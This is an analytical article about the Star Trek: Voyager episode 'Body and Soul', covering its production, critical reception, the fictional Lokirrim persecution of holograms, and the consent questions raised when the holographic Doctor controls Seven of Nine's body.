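# Star Trek: Voyager's "Body and Soul" and the persecution of photonic life

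## The episode, its characters and how it was made

"Body and Soul" is the seventh episode of the seventh and last season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science-fiction series about a starship stranded on the far side of the galaxy, decades of travel from Earth. UPN first broadcast it on 15 November 2000. In this body-swap comedy, the ship's doctor, a computer program that appears as a human hologram, escapes destruction by hiding in the body of a female crewmate. There he experiences food, drink and the pain of a pulled neck muscle for the first time. The aliens hunting him are at war with holograms who used to be their servants.

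### The characters

A hologram in *Star Trek* is a figure of light and force fields, run by a computer program and solid enough to shake hands. The Doctor (Robert Picardo) is an Emergency Medical Hologram, or EMH, designed to cover short emergencies, but Voyager lost its human medical staff at the start of its journey and the crew kept him running. By the seventh season he has been their only doctor for years, and has become vain, talkative and easily hurt. At first he could exist only in rooms fitted with projectors, such as the sickbay or the holodeck, which produces holographic places and people on request. The mobile emitter, a small device he wears on his sleeve, lets him go anywhere, but if someone takes it from him, he can't exist outside those rooms.

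Seven of Nine (Jeri Ryan) is human by birth. The Borg, a collective of half-machine beings who absorb other species by force, took her as a child and made her a drone. Voyager's crew freed her, but she keeps some of her Borg implants, which can hold a computer program. She is terse and exact and has little time for pleasure, so she is a bad match for the Doctor, which suits the plot very well. The third member of the party is Ensign Harry Kim (Garrett Wang), a young officer who spends most of the episode exasperated with both of them.

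Their captors are the Lokirrim, who call holograms "photonics". Captain Ranek (Fritz Sperberg) commands the patrol ship, and Lieutenant Jaryn (Megan Gallagher) is its medic and engineer. She is in love with Ranek, who does not know this until his prisoner tells him, according to the character guide on the fan site TrekCore.

### The plot

The Doctor, Seven and Kim are collecting samples from a comet aboard the Delta Flyer, Voyager's large shuttle, when a Lokirrim ship detects the Doctor and attacks. A beam begins to break up, or "decompile", his program, so Seven downloads him into her implants. The boarding party takes Seven and Kim prisoner and finds the Doctor's emitter empty. In the cell, the Doctor speaks through Seven's body and tells Kim, paraphrasing Mark Twain, "The reports of my decompilation have been greatly exaggerated."

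Ranek takes the Doctor, still in Seven's body, to the captured shuttle to explain its equipment. The Doctor demonstrates the food replicator with a cheesecake, and the two eat and drink until Ranek hands back the emitter, which he believes is Seven's medical device. The Doctor moves into it, and Seven, who was conscious throughout but had no control, objects to how he treated her body. She reluctantly lets him return because the Lokirrim would destroy him and because she can use the visits with Ranek to learn his command codes.

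The Doctor helps Jaryn with her patients and falls for her. Ranek kisses "Seven", who knocks him over. With the codes in Seven's memory, the Doctor invites Ranek aboard the shuttle, waltzes with him, sedates him and calls Voyager.

Voyager arrives and uses the codes to drop Ranek's shields. Ranek rigs the shields so that any shot would blow up his ship with the prisoners aboard. The Doctor then returns to his emitter in full view of the Lokirrim, Seven sabotages the shields, and a console explodes in Ranek's face. Captain Janeway is ready to beam her people out, but the Doctor stays to save Ranek. Back on Voyager, Seven brings foie gras and wine to sickbay and describes the tastes to the Doctor as she eats.

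Meanwhile Tuvok, Voyager's Vulcan security officer, suffers pon farr, the mating drive that Vulcans experience every seven years. The Doctor's medicine fails, so the pilot Tom Paris, standing in as medic, creates a hologram of Tuvok's wife for him. A second Lokirrim ship detects the holodeck and interrupts them.

Memory Alpha, the fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, points out that the script never explains why the Doctor doesn't stay switched off inside the emitter once he has it back. The writers needed him in Seven's body for the comedy, and they seem to have hoped viewers would overlook the gap.

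### Writing and direction

IMDb's *Body and Soul* credits the story to Michael Taylor, a writer on the *Voyager* staff, and the teleplay to Eric Morris "and" Phyllis Strong "&" Mike Sussman. In American screen credits, an ampersand joins writers who worked as a team, while "and" separates writers who worked apart. Here, Morris wrote a draft from Taylor's story, and Strong and Sussman rewrote it. IMDb also names Michael Ferdie, who received no screen credit, for the original concept.

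Bryan Fuller, another staff writer, described the same sequence in an interview with the magazine *Cinefantastique*, quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Body and Soul (Review)*. He thought the rewrite was "fantastic" and liked its lightness. Kenneth Biller, the showrunner (the producer who runs a series day to day), evidently agreed, because he offered both rewriters jobs as story editors. Robert Duncan McNeill, the episode's director, later called it "their first script". It was their first as a pair and Strong's first credited *Star Trek* teleplay, but Sussman had already worked on several *Voyager* episodes, including "Meld" and "The Swarm".

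The m0vie blog's reviewer sees this history as a sign of neglect, arguing that the senior producers had turned their attention to the next series, *Enterprise*, and that the regular writers farmed this episode out with little supervision, which made its plotting clumsy. The first claim is a fair enough description of the season, but the second is a guess. Nothing Fuller or Biller said suggests neglect, and the showrunner presumably read the rewrite that got the two freelancers hired.

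When Ranek tells his guest that he has never met a woman like her, the Doctor answers, "That's because there are no women like me." According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, Sussman identified the lines as a homage to a similar exchange in *Tootsie*, the 1982 comedy in which Dustin Hoffman plays an actor who finds work by posing as a woman. In both scenes, the man takes the words as praise for a remarkable woman, while the audience knows they are literally true.

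A second possible model is "Bodyswap", a 1989 episode of the British comedy *Red Dwarf* in which a hologram borrows a crewmate's living body and mistreats it. Earl Green, in the episode guide *Season 07 Star Trek Voyager*, thinks the story came from that episode. The resemblance is close, but neither Sussman nor anyone else on the production has been quoted as confirming the connection, and body-swap stories were common long before either series.

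McNeill plays Tom Paris, and this was his fourth and last *Voyager* episode as director. Megan Gallagher got the part of Jaryn without an audition. Her husband, the actor Jeff Yagher, was playing the leader of a revolt by holograms in "Flesh and Blood", a two-part story from the same season. She was visiting him on set when the producer Merri Howard asked whether she was free.

McNeill said the producers were moving the episode up for November "sweeps", the weeks when American networks measured their audiences to set advertising prices. Memory Alpha dates some second-unit filming inside the shuttle to 26 October, twenty days before the broadcast. The change put two stories about rebellious holograms into a single month. *New 'Body and Soul' Information* (Amy, 2000), a report for the fan news site TrekToday, quotes Picardo in October finding it "hard to believe" that the series had back-to-back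 shows about hologram uprisings. He explained the Lokirrim conflict at some length, then described the episode's "basic slant" as the Doctor being inside Seven and controlling her.

### Ryan's imitation of Picardo

That slant made the episode depend almost entirely on Jeri Ryan. She had to play Robert Picardo's character for most of the running time, including the scenes in which he makes little effort to pass as Seven. His weak imitation is enough because Ranek and Jaryn have never met Seven, so only Kim and the viewer can tell how unlike her he sounds.

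Picardo had faced a similar problem in the film comedy *Innerspace*, he told Michelle Erica Green (2000) in *Star Trek: Voyager – An Interview with Robert Picardo*. He had to play his own role as Martin Short would play it, so he asked Short to read the lines on video and picked out the inflections he wanted. For "Body and Soul", he offered Ryan the same help. McNeill taped Picardo performing Seven's side of the scenes, and Ryan studied the tape. Picardo said she took from it certain expressions, the eye-rolls and a piece of comic business with the cheesecake, and told him it was "a lot of fun being you".

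It is slightly uncertain how much Picardo recorded. Keith DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, supposes that he performed all of the Doctor's lines for Ryan. Sussman, who was Memory Alpha's source and was closer to the production, says Picardo performed many of the scenes. Either way, Ryan chose what to use from the tape, much as Picardo had chosen from Short's.

Ryan had a similar showcase in the fifth-season episode "Infinite Regress", in which Seven takes on the personalities of people the Borg had assimilated. DeCandido finds her performance in "Body and Soul" more impressive. Ryan could invent the earlier characters because nobody had seen them before, but viewers could compare her imitation of Picardo with six years of his own performances. The m0vie blog credits Ryan with letting viewers work out who is in Seven's body before the scene in the cell confirms it, when the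 only clue is how Seven stands and speaks.

### Reception as a comedy

Before the broadcast, McNeill said he expected the episode to become a classic and that the production had been "as successful as *Star Trek* has ever been" with broad comedy. He was promoting an episode he had directed, which makes him a poor judge of its success. Biller, however, was looking back when he told *Star Trek: The Magazine* that it was one of two standalone episodes of the season that made him especially proud. He singled out McNeill's direction and Ryan's acting and called the episode "a real crowd-pleaser".

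Within days, one critic had praised Ryan's acting and another had criticised the script. *'Body And Soul' Reviewed* (Christian, 2000) reported a favourable poll of TrekToday's readers and presented both critics' views. Michelle Erica Green, who had interviewed Picardo, had seen several of the cast imitate one another at conventions and ranked Ryan above all of them. O. Deus, of the site TrekWeb, thought the episode "swallows two interesting plot ideas inside a one-shot gimmick", and added that anyone who had seen the trailer had seen most of it.

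In a review excerpted in *Two New Voyager Reviews* (Amy, 2000), David Sluss objected to the acting. He found Ryan's imitation of Picardo irritating after a while, and he noticed that Picardo overplays the opening scene, a speech about the miracle of life, as though to prepare the audience for Ryan's exaggerations later. A viewer could just as well take this as good planning. Sluss gave the writers some credit for finally dealing with Tuvok's pon farr but complained that they made the cure too easy.

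On 22 November, Amy (2000) quoted two more critics in *Another Couple of 'Body and Soul' Reviews*, and they disagreed about the subplot. A reviewer who signed himself AntonyF thought the writers had put so little effort into Tuvok that he might as well have had the flu. Jeff Bond was won over to the episode by the scene in which Paris suggests the holodeck. He gave it a B+ and admired McNeill's "understated farce", especially when "Seven" orders a second slice of cheesecake and passes the half-eaten first one to the captain.

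Later critics have mostly followed this pattern, rating Ryan highly and the rest of the episode lower. In 2018, the m0vie blog called the script limp and complained, among other things, that the opening scene fails to set up the theme because the Doctor urges Seven to admire laboratory samples when he should be urging her to enjoy life. That seems too strict, since the scene already introduces the quarrel they will have for the rest of the episode. The Doctor looks at a cell and raves about literature and empires, and Seven suggests that his visual subroutines are malfunctioning.

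The blog's other charge, that the episode makes two "gay panic" jokes, is harder to dismiss. One is Ranek's pursuit of a woman who is really a man, and the other is the Doctor's attraction to Jaryn, who thinks she is talking to a woman. DeCandido believes the script stops short of gay panic. He argues that the kiss is unwelcome because neither the Doctor nor Seven would want a romance with the man who locked them up, and that Jaryn is not interested because she wants Ranek. This explains the characters' behavior well, but it explains less well why the scenes are funny. When the Doctor, back in his own form, tells Ranek that many women would appreciate him but "I'm just not one of them", the joke depends on Ranek having courted a man without knowing it, as does the line from *Tootsie*.

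None of this has hurt the episode's standing as a comedy. Den of Geek gave it an honourable mention alongside its ten best *Voyager* episodes in 2012. Will Stape listed it among the funniest *Star Trek* episodes for TrekNews in 2017, and Comic Book Resources placed it in a top twenty out of more than 700 episodes in 2019. McNeill and Wang returned to it in April 2023 on their podcast *The Delta Flyers*, in an instalment that TheTVDB's *Body and Soul* (2024) lists at 141 minutes. Two years later, another podcast instalment, Mission Log's *Body and Soul*, introduced it as the one where the Doctor hides from "anti-hologram zealots" in Seven's body.

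DeCandido gave the episode 7 out of 10. He called it an acting exercise and enjoyed it as one, but he wanted to know more about the photonic insurgents, whose war sounded to him very much like a slave revolt.

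## How the Lokirrim hunt photonic beings, and why

### From detection to arrest

The Lokirrim patrol ship fires on the Delta Flyer before sending any message. When Kim hails it and says he means no harm, the Lokirrim answer that he is carrying "suspected photonic insurgents". Kim realizes they mean the Doctor and tells them that the "photonic" is only the ship's chief medical officer. They then shoot out his thrusters, according to the plot summary at Memory Alpha.

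The Lokirrim say "suspected", but what they do next doesn't depend on whether the suspicion is right. They pull the shuttle towards their ship with a tractor beam and turn a disruption field on it. The field decompiles a hologram from a distance without hurting anyone else aboard. In the October interview that Amy reported, Picardo described the process as being "de-compiled by remote control".

Four armed soldiers beam over only after the field has been active, and demand the photonic. Seven says they have already destroyed him. The soldiers take the mobile emitter and the comet samples, believing the samples are for making biological weapons, and lock up Seven and Kim.

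The Lokirrim therefore carry out the sentence, as far as they know, before they search the ship. A search might have helped the Doctor, because the shuttle was full of his laboratory work and two witnesses could explain what he was doing there. theLogBook's *Body And Soul* defines a photonic insurgent as "an unauthorized hologram". The word "insurgent" normally implies rebellion, but this definition fits the patrol's use of the term very well.

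Ranek is nearly as suspicious of his living prisoners. He accuses them of smuggling insurgents and weapons material, remarks that the Flyer's weapons and reinforced hull are very sophisticated for a smuggler's ship, and asks whether the food replicator can make bioweapons. But he feeds them, questions them and waits for the answers. If the charges were true, Kim and Seven would be the insurgents' accomplices in a biological attack. Yet the Lokirrim put them in a cell and use the disruption field only on the Doctor. The only difference they know of between him and the other two is that he is a hologram.

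The Doctor's escape shows how little the Lokirrim learn from their sensors. Once Seven has downloaded him into her implants, he works in the Lokirrim sickbay and visits the bridge without setting off an alarm, though his program, memories and loyalties are unchanged. Jaryn's scanner identifies him only when he steps out in his own form near the end. By then he has helped to steal the captain's command codes, drugged the captain and called in a much stronger ship. He had done the Lokirrim no harm when they detected him, and he does nearly all of his plotting against them while he is hidden from their sensors.

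### The ban

A second patrol ship finds Voyager by the same method. Its unnamed captain has detected the holodeck, where Tuvok is with a hologram of his wife, T'Pel. He orders Voyager to drop its shields and prepare for boarding, and he fires a disruption field that makes T'Pel flicker. Captain Janeway has his weapon destroyed and asks why he fired it. He answers that the Lokirrim forbid photonic technology in their space.

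The Lokirrim are at war with photonic rebels, but their ban also covers photonics that have nothing to do with the rebellion. Paris has just had the computer create a hologram of T'Pel from pictures, and she has no part in the uprising, yet the Lokirrim captain fires at her as Ranek fired at the Doctor. The Lokirrim use the word "photonic" for both beings and equipment, and their weapon works against both.

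Janeway has the holodeck switched off, which DeCandido interprets as a show of good faith, but the Lokirrim captain still insists on an inspection. Janeway then gives him a choice between having his ship destroyed and escorting Voyager through Lokirrim space, scanning constantly to make sure nobody uses a hologram. He chooses the escort. BreezeWiki's *Lokirrim*, a copy of Memory Alpha's page on the species, attributes her success to Voyager having "significantly outgunned" him.

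Kim lost his engines because he told a Lokirrim captain the truth. Janeway gets safe passage by making a threat, though she also accepts the ban. The ban has little effect on her crew because her holographic doctor happens to be away. If he were on board, he would have to be switched off for the whole crossing, leaving the crew without a doctor. The episode leaves this out, perhaps because the scene is meant to interrupt Tuvok's evening.

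### The war and the viral weapon

The Lokirrim do have a real enemy. Jaryn's sickbay holds patients with synaptic failure, which would mean that their nerve cells can no longer pass signals to one another. According to TrekCore's character guide, the cause is a viral weapon used by the photonics. A hologram has no cells to infect, so the rebels can presumably release a virus without endangering themselves. A patrol therefore has good reason to worry about jars of unfamiliar organic matter.

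To Ranek, the Flyer looks suspicious. It is an unfamiliar ship with heavy weapons and armour, and a hologram aboard is handling biological samples. Kim's assurance that the hologram is the ship's doctor is weak evidence, because anyone smuggling an insurgent would say the same.

This is a strong case for stopping the shuttle, impounding the samples and holding the crew until somebody could check their story. It could even justify a wartime rule that every hologram in the area must be switched off. None of these measures requires the disruption field. Ranek had already crippled the Flyer, which couldn't escape or call for help. He could have ordered Kim to shut the Doctor down and hand over the emitter with the program inside it. The Doctor would then have been less dangerous than almost any other prisoner, and if he had been a rebel, he might also have been worth questioning.

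Ranek sends the Doctor, still disguised as Seven, to help in sickbay, where he develops a treatment for the virus. Jaryn's patients would not have received it if the disruption field had killed him.

### Jaryn's account of Emmik

While they work, Jaryn tells "Seven" about Emmik, the photonic servant her family kept before the uprising, who has since joined it. She believes she is talking to another organic medic, so she has no reason to win over a hologram or guard her words around one. Darren Mooney quotes the conversation in his review for the m0vie blog.

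"We never treated him like a servant, but he turned against us anyway," Jaryn says. But Emmik was a servant, and she has just described him as one. She is talking about the family's manners, and a household can be polite to someone who isn't free to leave. Her "anyway" suggests she thinks kindness should have secured his loyalty. She also takes the revolt personally, treating a war between two populations as something Emmik did to "us".

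The Doctor then asks, "Is it possible he felt subjugated?" Mooney calls this the weakest possible push-back, and it is certainly mild. The Doctor asks only about Emmik's feelings, which leaves open whether Emmik was in fact subjugated. But the Doctor could not have argued openly for the rights of holograms, because he is hiding aboard the ship of people who would destroy him, and he is falling in love with the woman he is questioning. He does raise the possibility that the photonics had a reason.

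"I don't see how," Jaryn answers, and there is no sign that she is lying. She says that Emmik "lived his own life, pursued his own interests". She means this as a defence of her family, but it is better evidence that Emmik was more than an appliance. Nobody says that a food replicator has a life and interests, or feels betrayed when one breaks down. If Emmik had a life and interests of his own, he could want more than the household allowed him, and the disruption field kills beings whom the Lokirrim themselves have known as individuals.

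Finally she says that Emmik was part of the family, and adds, "At least I thought he was." This is the closest she comes to doubt, but she only questions whether he ever cared for them, not whether a member of the family would have been its servant.

Other Lokirrim seem to have felt as Jaryn does. According to BreezeWiki, many felt betrayed by holograms with whom they "thought they had close relationships". It also says that the Lokirrim "employed" holograms as workers, which leaves unclear whether the holograms could quit. STF Wiki's *Photonic Lifeforms*, a fan reference page, says that these self-aware holograms were servants or looked after children, and that the war often divided friends "such as Jaryn and Emmik". The page presents the friendship as fact, but it is Jaryn's account, and Emmik never appears to give his own.

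Later descriptions of the revolt disagree. According to SlashFilm's *What Are Photonics?* (January 2026), the Lokirrim invented holographic soldiers to fight their wars, which doesn't fit Emmik, a family servant with interests of his own. Memory Beta, a wiki for *Star Trek* material outside the official continuity, summarises a different version from a role-playing game sourcebook. In that version, the Lokirrim had used holograms for centuries, some programs became sentient and found a place in Lokirrim society, and the uprising began around the 2360s. The war would therefore have been going on for years by 2377, when the episode is set. The game's writers added this background long after the broadcast, so it can't settle what the episode's writers intended. Jaryn also says Emmik had a place in society, but what kind of place is disputed.

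### A slave revolt or a prejudice corrected

DeCandido, who thought the war sounded like a slave revolt, bases his reading on Jaryn's talk of family, which he calls "exactly the kind of thing clueless oppressors say about their servants/slaves". On this reading, Jaryn can be honest, kind and fond of Emmik and still misunderstand his position, because she saw the household only as one of the people being served. DeCandido blames the writers' failure to explore this on the time given to Ryan's impersonation.

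Picardo's description supports this. He told his interviewer that holograms in this region are "fugitives" and that "the photonics are in serfdom". A serf is bound to a lord and may not leave, which is much harsher than employment. Picardo was an actor summarising a plot before the broadcast, so his phrase is weaker evidence than a line of dialogue. It also suggests a different motive for the hunt, since people who pursue a runaway serf usually want him back at work, and the Lokirrim make no attempt to recover the Doctor or put him to use. Serfdom may be a fair word for what the photonics rebelled against, but the patrols act as if the Lokirrim have given up on having servants and now want the photonics dead.

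Mooney also sees a population rising against its oppressors, and he is much angrier with the writers about it. He points out that only the Lokirrim give an account of the conflict, and only their casualties appear on screen. He argues that the writers present Jaryn as trustworthy throughout so that the audience will believe what she says about Emmik. He finds the same sympathies in the series' first two seasons, whose villains, the Kazon, were former slaves. In the episode "Alliances", Janeway tells the Kazon's former enslavers that "in many ways we're in the same predicament". Mooney connects this with the Los Angeles riots and with fears in the city where Hollywood writers lived and worked in the 1990s.

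He is right about the point of view. No rebel speaks, and only the Lokirrim describe what the rebels did or what was done to them. His explanation from Los Angeles is plausible, but he quotes no writer who confirms it. He also goes too far when he says that viewers are meant to believe Jaryn about Emmik. A viewer can trust her to report her own feelings and still notice how little she knows about his. Her listener is a hologram whom the audience has followed for more than six seasons and whom her people have just tried to destroy. The writers also had him ask the question about subjugation, which they didn't need if they wanted her account to go unchallenged. But they didn't follow it up, so a viewer who isn't listening for it could easily take the scene as the sad story of an ungrateful servant.

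A more hopeful reading is that the episode is about correcting a prejudice. Theme Ontology's *Body and Soul story*, an entry in a database that sorts fiction by theme, lists "having a preconception challenged" among the story's three central themes, because the Doctor upsets Ranek's ideas about photonics. It ranks "AI prejudice in society" one level lower. That ranking fits the episode's emphasis, since the writers gave Ranek and Jaryn names, jokes and unrequited love but kept the war in the background.

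The scene over drinks aboard the Flyer already supports this reading. The Doctor, speaking as Seven, describes her relationship with the crewmate she has lost and makes Ranek feel guilty for destroying him. That guilt helps the Doctor get the emitter back. In introducing her interview with Picardo, Green described the Lokirrim as a species that hates holograms, but a man who simply hated them would not have felt guilty about destroying one. Ranek may only be sorry to have upset an attractive woman, but he understands that a photonic was somebody's friend, even while he still believes this one was an insurgent.

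### The Doctor saves Ranek

The hopeful reading depends mostly on the ending. When the Doctor appears in his own form on the Lokirrim bridge, Jaryn scans him and confirms that he is a photonic. Seven hands him a captured weapon to cover the crew, but he is so nervous that they soon take it from him. Ranek then ignores Seven's warning not to restart the sabotaged shields, and the explosion injures him badly.

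Voyager can now beam its people out, but the Doctor asks Janeway to wait so he can treat Ranek. Jaryn orders him to keep away. She had confided her love for Ranek to the Doctor when she thought he was Seven, and he tells her that she will never forgive herself if Ranek dies. He makes no argument about photonics in general, and she has little time to consider one. She is frightened for Ranek and the Doctor is the best physician in the room, so she lets him work.

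Afterwards Ranek, who still distrusts photonics, thanks the Doctor for saving his life. The Doctor tells him that "aside from a few awkward moments, I enjoyed our time together". He tells Jaryn that he doesn't expect the experience to change her opinion of photonics but hopes it is a start, and she says she hopes so too. According to TrekCore's guide, she re-evaluates her opinion of holograms, which is a little stronger than what she says.

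The Doctor was free to go, but he stayed to treat a man who had tried to kill him. This is good evidence about the Doctor himself. It also refutes the patrols' assumption that any photonic they detect is an insurgent, because one clear exception disproves such a rule. If Ranek thinks it through, he has a reason to ask questions next time before he turns on the disruption field.

The rescue has no such bearing on the photonics who rebelled. The Doctor was never a Lokirrim servant and took no part in the uprising, so his conduct can't show whether they had good reason to rebel or whether using a viral weapon was defensible. Nor should they have to be as obliging as he is to deserve freedom. If Emmik was held in servitude, he was wronged whether or not he would have saved a Lokirrim officer's life. Jaryn may even draw the wrong lesson from the rescue, since the Doctor earns her thanks by looking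 after her people with great skill and asking for nothing in return, which is roughly what her family had wanted from Emmik.

Jaryn's history also complicates the idea that getting to know a hologram cures the prejudice. She grew up knowing one well and was fond of him, and her bitterness began when he decided to leave. The Doctor never refuses her anything before he returns to Voyager, so she doesn't find out how she would react if he did.

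The ban remains in force and the war continues. Ranek commands only one patrol ship and has not promised to do anything with it. The captain who fired on the holodeck has learned nothing about any of this. In his most recent encounter with people who use photonic technology, Janeway forced her terms on him, then disabled his ship anyway and left it drifting without power when she went to rescue her crew.

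## The Doctor in Seven of Nine's body: sensation and consent

### Who is in control

As the disruption field begins to destroy the Doctor, he begs Seven to do something, and she downloads him into her Borg implants. In the script, he goes into her "cybernetic matrix", while Picardo said "optic implant" in the interview quoted by TrekToday. Once there, the Doctor finds that he has complete control of her body.

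The Doctor tells Kim, as a physician would, that Seven is physically fine and that, as for her consciousness, "I'm assuming it's submerged". He admits he can't be sure until he has left her body and examined her, and he looks forward to writing the case up for Starfleet's medical journal. The studio's advance synopsis, reproduced in *'Body And Soul' Plot & Crew Info* (Christian, 2000), went further and described him as "taking over her consciousness". In the finished episode he controls her body, but Seven is aware of all that happens to her, including what her body feels. She can't move or speak, and the Doctor gets no sign that she is there.

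*Star Trek* had told stories about one mind controlling another's body before, usually with a villain in the Doctor's place. Grech (2013), in *Brain and Dualism in Star Trek*, collects dozens of stories in which a mind leaves its body or enters someone else's. In "Power Play", alien criminals possess three officers, one of whom remembers "hearing my own voice, but not being able to control any of it". A woman possessed by an evil spirit in "The Assignment" says that trying to do anything was like being stuck in sand. Grech notes that hosts are rarely willing and that most of these stories are morality plays in which the crew must drive out the intruder. The Doctor, however, is a friend, and the crew repeatedly return him to Seven's body.

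### What he feels

The Doctor immediately enjoys touch and breathing. The first thing he smells is Kim's sweat, which he doesn't enjoy. Kim then says his uniform probably tastes better than the prison rations, but the Doctor finds them "exquisite", describes the food sliding down Seven's esophagus, and eats Kim's share too. The desserts and drinks aboard the shuttle leave him slurring and staggering. Later he gets a cramp in the trapezius, the muscle between neck and shoulder, and becomes aroused when Jaryn massages it.

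DeCandido points out that the Doctor had already eaten holographic food on the holodeck in an earlier episode, "Heroes and Demons". A hologram can evidently chew and swallow, but if bad rations amaze him in Seven's body, he can't have got much sensation from that earlier meal. He must also be able to detect pressure and texture, since he performs surgery, yet touch delights him in her body as though he had only ever measured it. The episode implies that a hologram registers the physical world without feeling much of it, which is odd given how easily the Doctor's feelings are hurt.

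The Doctor thinks he is missing something. He tells Seven that he would love to have every day what she denies herself. In DeCandido's summary of the argument, her nearly ascetic habits would make her an excellent hologram. A reader commenting on Mooney's review found this a bit "reactionary", because the main plot and Tuvok's evening with a holographic wife both suggest that bodies are better than their photonic imitations. The worry is reasonable in a story about people who despise photonics. But the Doctor only envies Seven's senses, which a mere appliance wouldn't do, and he never suggests that lacking them makes him less of a person.

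"Lifesigns", broadcast in February 1996, had moved a mind the other way, from an organic body to a holographic one. Danara Pel, a Vidiian physician, is dying of the Phage, a disease that has ravaged her species. According to TrekCore's *Lifesigns Synopsis*, the Doctor puts her body into stasis, transfers her synaptic patterns to sickbay's computer and gives her a holographic body that looks as she would without the disease. They begin to fall in love. TrekToday's *Lifesigns* adds that she then tries to sabotage his work on her real body because she would rather die than return to it.

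Pel is as pleased with a holographic body as the Doctor later is with an organic one, and her reason is more serious than his enjoyment of cheesecake. But she can't stay in hers. According to Jammer's Reviews' *Lifesigns*, her patterns will degrade within days unless the Doctor restores them to her biological brain. In one version of the ending, she chose to remain a hologram and die. A member of the production, quoted in MetaFilter's *Lifesigns Rewatch*, said they rejected it as "an irresponsible message to send" about illness.

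The same MetaFilter page says that, at least by the fourth season, the writers intended the couple to have had sex off screen. If so, the Doctor had experienced some physical pleasure as a hologram long before Jaryn's massage. The two episodes don't fit together very well, because "Lifesigns" makes a holographic body seem a good thing to have, while the Doctor's loss of self-control over dessert in "Body and Soul" depends on it being a poor one.

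### Consent, from one transfer to the next

The Doctor enters Seven's body three times. The first time, there is no time to discuss terms, and it is slightly unclear who transferred him. Grech quotes the Doctor as saying "I downloaded my programme", which would make it his own act, but Memory Alpha, DeCandido and Picardo all say that Seven downloaded him. If they are right, she agreed to save his life, but not to anything he later did with her mouth and stomach. He didn't ask her because he believed she was unconscious, but that is a poor excuse from a physician, who ought to take more care of a body when its owner can't object.

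Once the Doctor is back in the emitter, he tells Seven she has had a shock and offers to explain. "I know exactly what's happened," she replies. "You've been abusing my body." He pleads that his program didn't include the role of spy and that he had to improvise. Seven points out that his improvising included eating a whole cheesecake and three servings of Ktarian chocolate puffs, and that she is the one who now feels ill. His defence is partly sound, since eating with Ranek did get the emitter back. But he had already enjoyed eating the rations before he had anyone to spy on.

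Seven had lost control of her body before. The Borg took it when she was a child, and Voyager's crew altered it again without asking when they freed her. Tyrrell (2021), drawing on the disability scholar Alison Kafer, describes how Seven woke from that surgery in a rage and demanded, "What have you done to me?" The Doctor tried to explain the procedure to her. Kafer criticizes the presumption that everyone wants the same future, and Tyrrell finds it in Janeway's decision to "cure" Seven of being Borg. The Doctor presumes much the same when he lectures Seven about pleasure. He might have known better, since Seven had objected when Janeway tampered with his memory, as recounted in *Latent Image* (2021), a recap on Tor.com.

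Seven at first refuses to take the Doctor back. Kim persuades her by pointing out that the Lokirrim would destroy the Doctor if they found him, leaving her and Kim no chance of escape. She can hardly refuse after that, but she gets better terms. The Doctor promises not to drink, she gets the job of watching for Ranek's command codes, and she knows this time that she will be awake. This is much closer to real consent than the first transfer was, though she still can't withdraw it. Once the Doctor is in control, she can't speak, and only he can enforce his promise. When he stays away too long, Kim has to fake a seizure to get him back to the cell.

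On the bridge, the Doctor keeps his word and turns down a glass of synthehol, an alcohol substitute that DeCandido says is strong enough to make Seven drunk. Ranek then kisses him, not knowing that two people are present. Seven, whose mouth he is kissing, can neither agree nor push him away, so the Doctor pushes him away for her.

The massage is harder to judge. Jaryn means it as treatment, and Memory Alpha says the Doctor pulls away as soon as he notices his arousal and the look on Seven's face. He can't be blamed much for an involuntary reaction that he cuts short. His behaviour beforehand is worse. According to TrekCore's character guide, he becomes jealous when he learns that Jaryn loves Ranek, and tells her she should find someone like him. He is using Seven's face and voice to court Jaryn, although Seven has no interest in the courtship and Jaryn doesn't know who is courting her.

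Seven confronts him about all this when he next returns to the emitter. He insists that the massage was "entirely therapeutic", and she answers, "You became sexually aroused in my body!" He is embarrassed at first, then criticises her for never allowing herself any of life's pleasures, and says that indulgences are what make life worth living. This is quite good advice to a friend, but it fails as a defence, because Seven's decision to forgo these pleasures doesn't give him permission to enjoy them in her body. Kim stops the quarrel so that they can plan their escape.

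The third transfer gets them aboard the Flyer, where the Doctor drinks a toast with Ranek before sedating him. This breaks his promise after only one visit, unless Seven had released him from it. Memory Alpha's scene-by-scene summary doesn't mention that she did. He has a better excuse than before, because he needs Ranek to relax and Seven wants the plan to work.

In the last scene, Seven responds to his speech by bringing foie gras and Château d'Yquem, a sweet French wine, to sickbay. The Doctor reminds her that wine doesn't agree with her. "If I become sick I won't have far to go," she says. This time he raises her health before she drinks, and she decides for herself whether to take the risk. She has accepted his point that pleasure is worth having, but now she is the one eating, and she describes the experience to him.

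### The accusation and the jokes

Mooney thinks the writers should never have used the line "You've been abusing my body" as they did. It comes just before a commercial break, with the music rising, and he believes they put it there only because they needed a cliffhanger. He points out that the series had heavily sexualised Seven since her arrival, and that in "Retrospect" it had given her a repressed memory of an assault. *Star Trek* had also treated interference with someone's mind as a form of assault, most notably in "Violations". An audience in 2000 could reasonably have expected the episode to pursue the accusation, but after the break the argument is about cheesecake.

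Mooney overstates it slightly when he says the matter is "never really raised again". Seven raises it herself after the massage, in plainly sexual terms, and her refusal to take the Doctor back shows that she meant it. But Kim ends both arguments by reminding everyone of the escape, and the script never addresses what the Doctor owes her, so Mooney's main complaint stands. The publicity was no more thoughtful. When Green asked Picardo what it was like being inside Seven of Nine, Picardo answered "but not in a fun way", a joke he said he had been waiting fifteen years to steal.

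The jokes about gender also depend on who is in the body. When Jaryn offers to introduce "Seven" to her brother, the Doctor is annoyed because he wants Jaryn for himself. DeCandido, who sees no gay panic in the script, still thinks the plot "dances on the edge of tiresome heteronormativity". Mooney, who does see gay panic in it, concedes that the jokes could have been much worse, since the Doctor and the Lokirrim part on good terms. The jokes bother him more because *Star Trek* in those years avoided same-sex relationships for fear of offending conservative viewers, and even *Deep Space Nine*, though bolder, approached the subject indirectly.

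These views conflict less than they seem to. DeCandido is describing how the characters behave. Ranek and Jaryn are shocked when they learn whom they had been talking to, but they are troubled that he is a photonic, not that he is a man. Mooney is describing what the series was willing to show, which was a woman attracted to another woman only if she was really a man.

### Does the story need a soul?

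That "really" implies that the man is his mind and that the body is something he happens to be wearing. Grech argues that *Star Trek* nearly always presents people this way. He defines mind-body dualism, which René Descartes made famous, as the idea that the mind is to some degree non-physical and doesn't depend completely on the body. In his account, the franchise's writers believe in souls but are embarrassed by the word, so they use terms like "neural energy" or "anaphasic energy" instead. They also nearly always give the mind an organic or mechanical container. He sums up their view with a phrase from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who called us "patterns that perpetuate themselves". If a person is a pattern, somebody could copy it or move it to another body.

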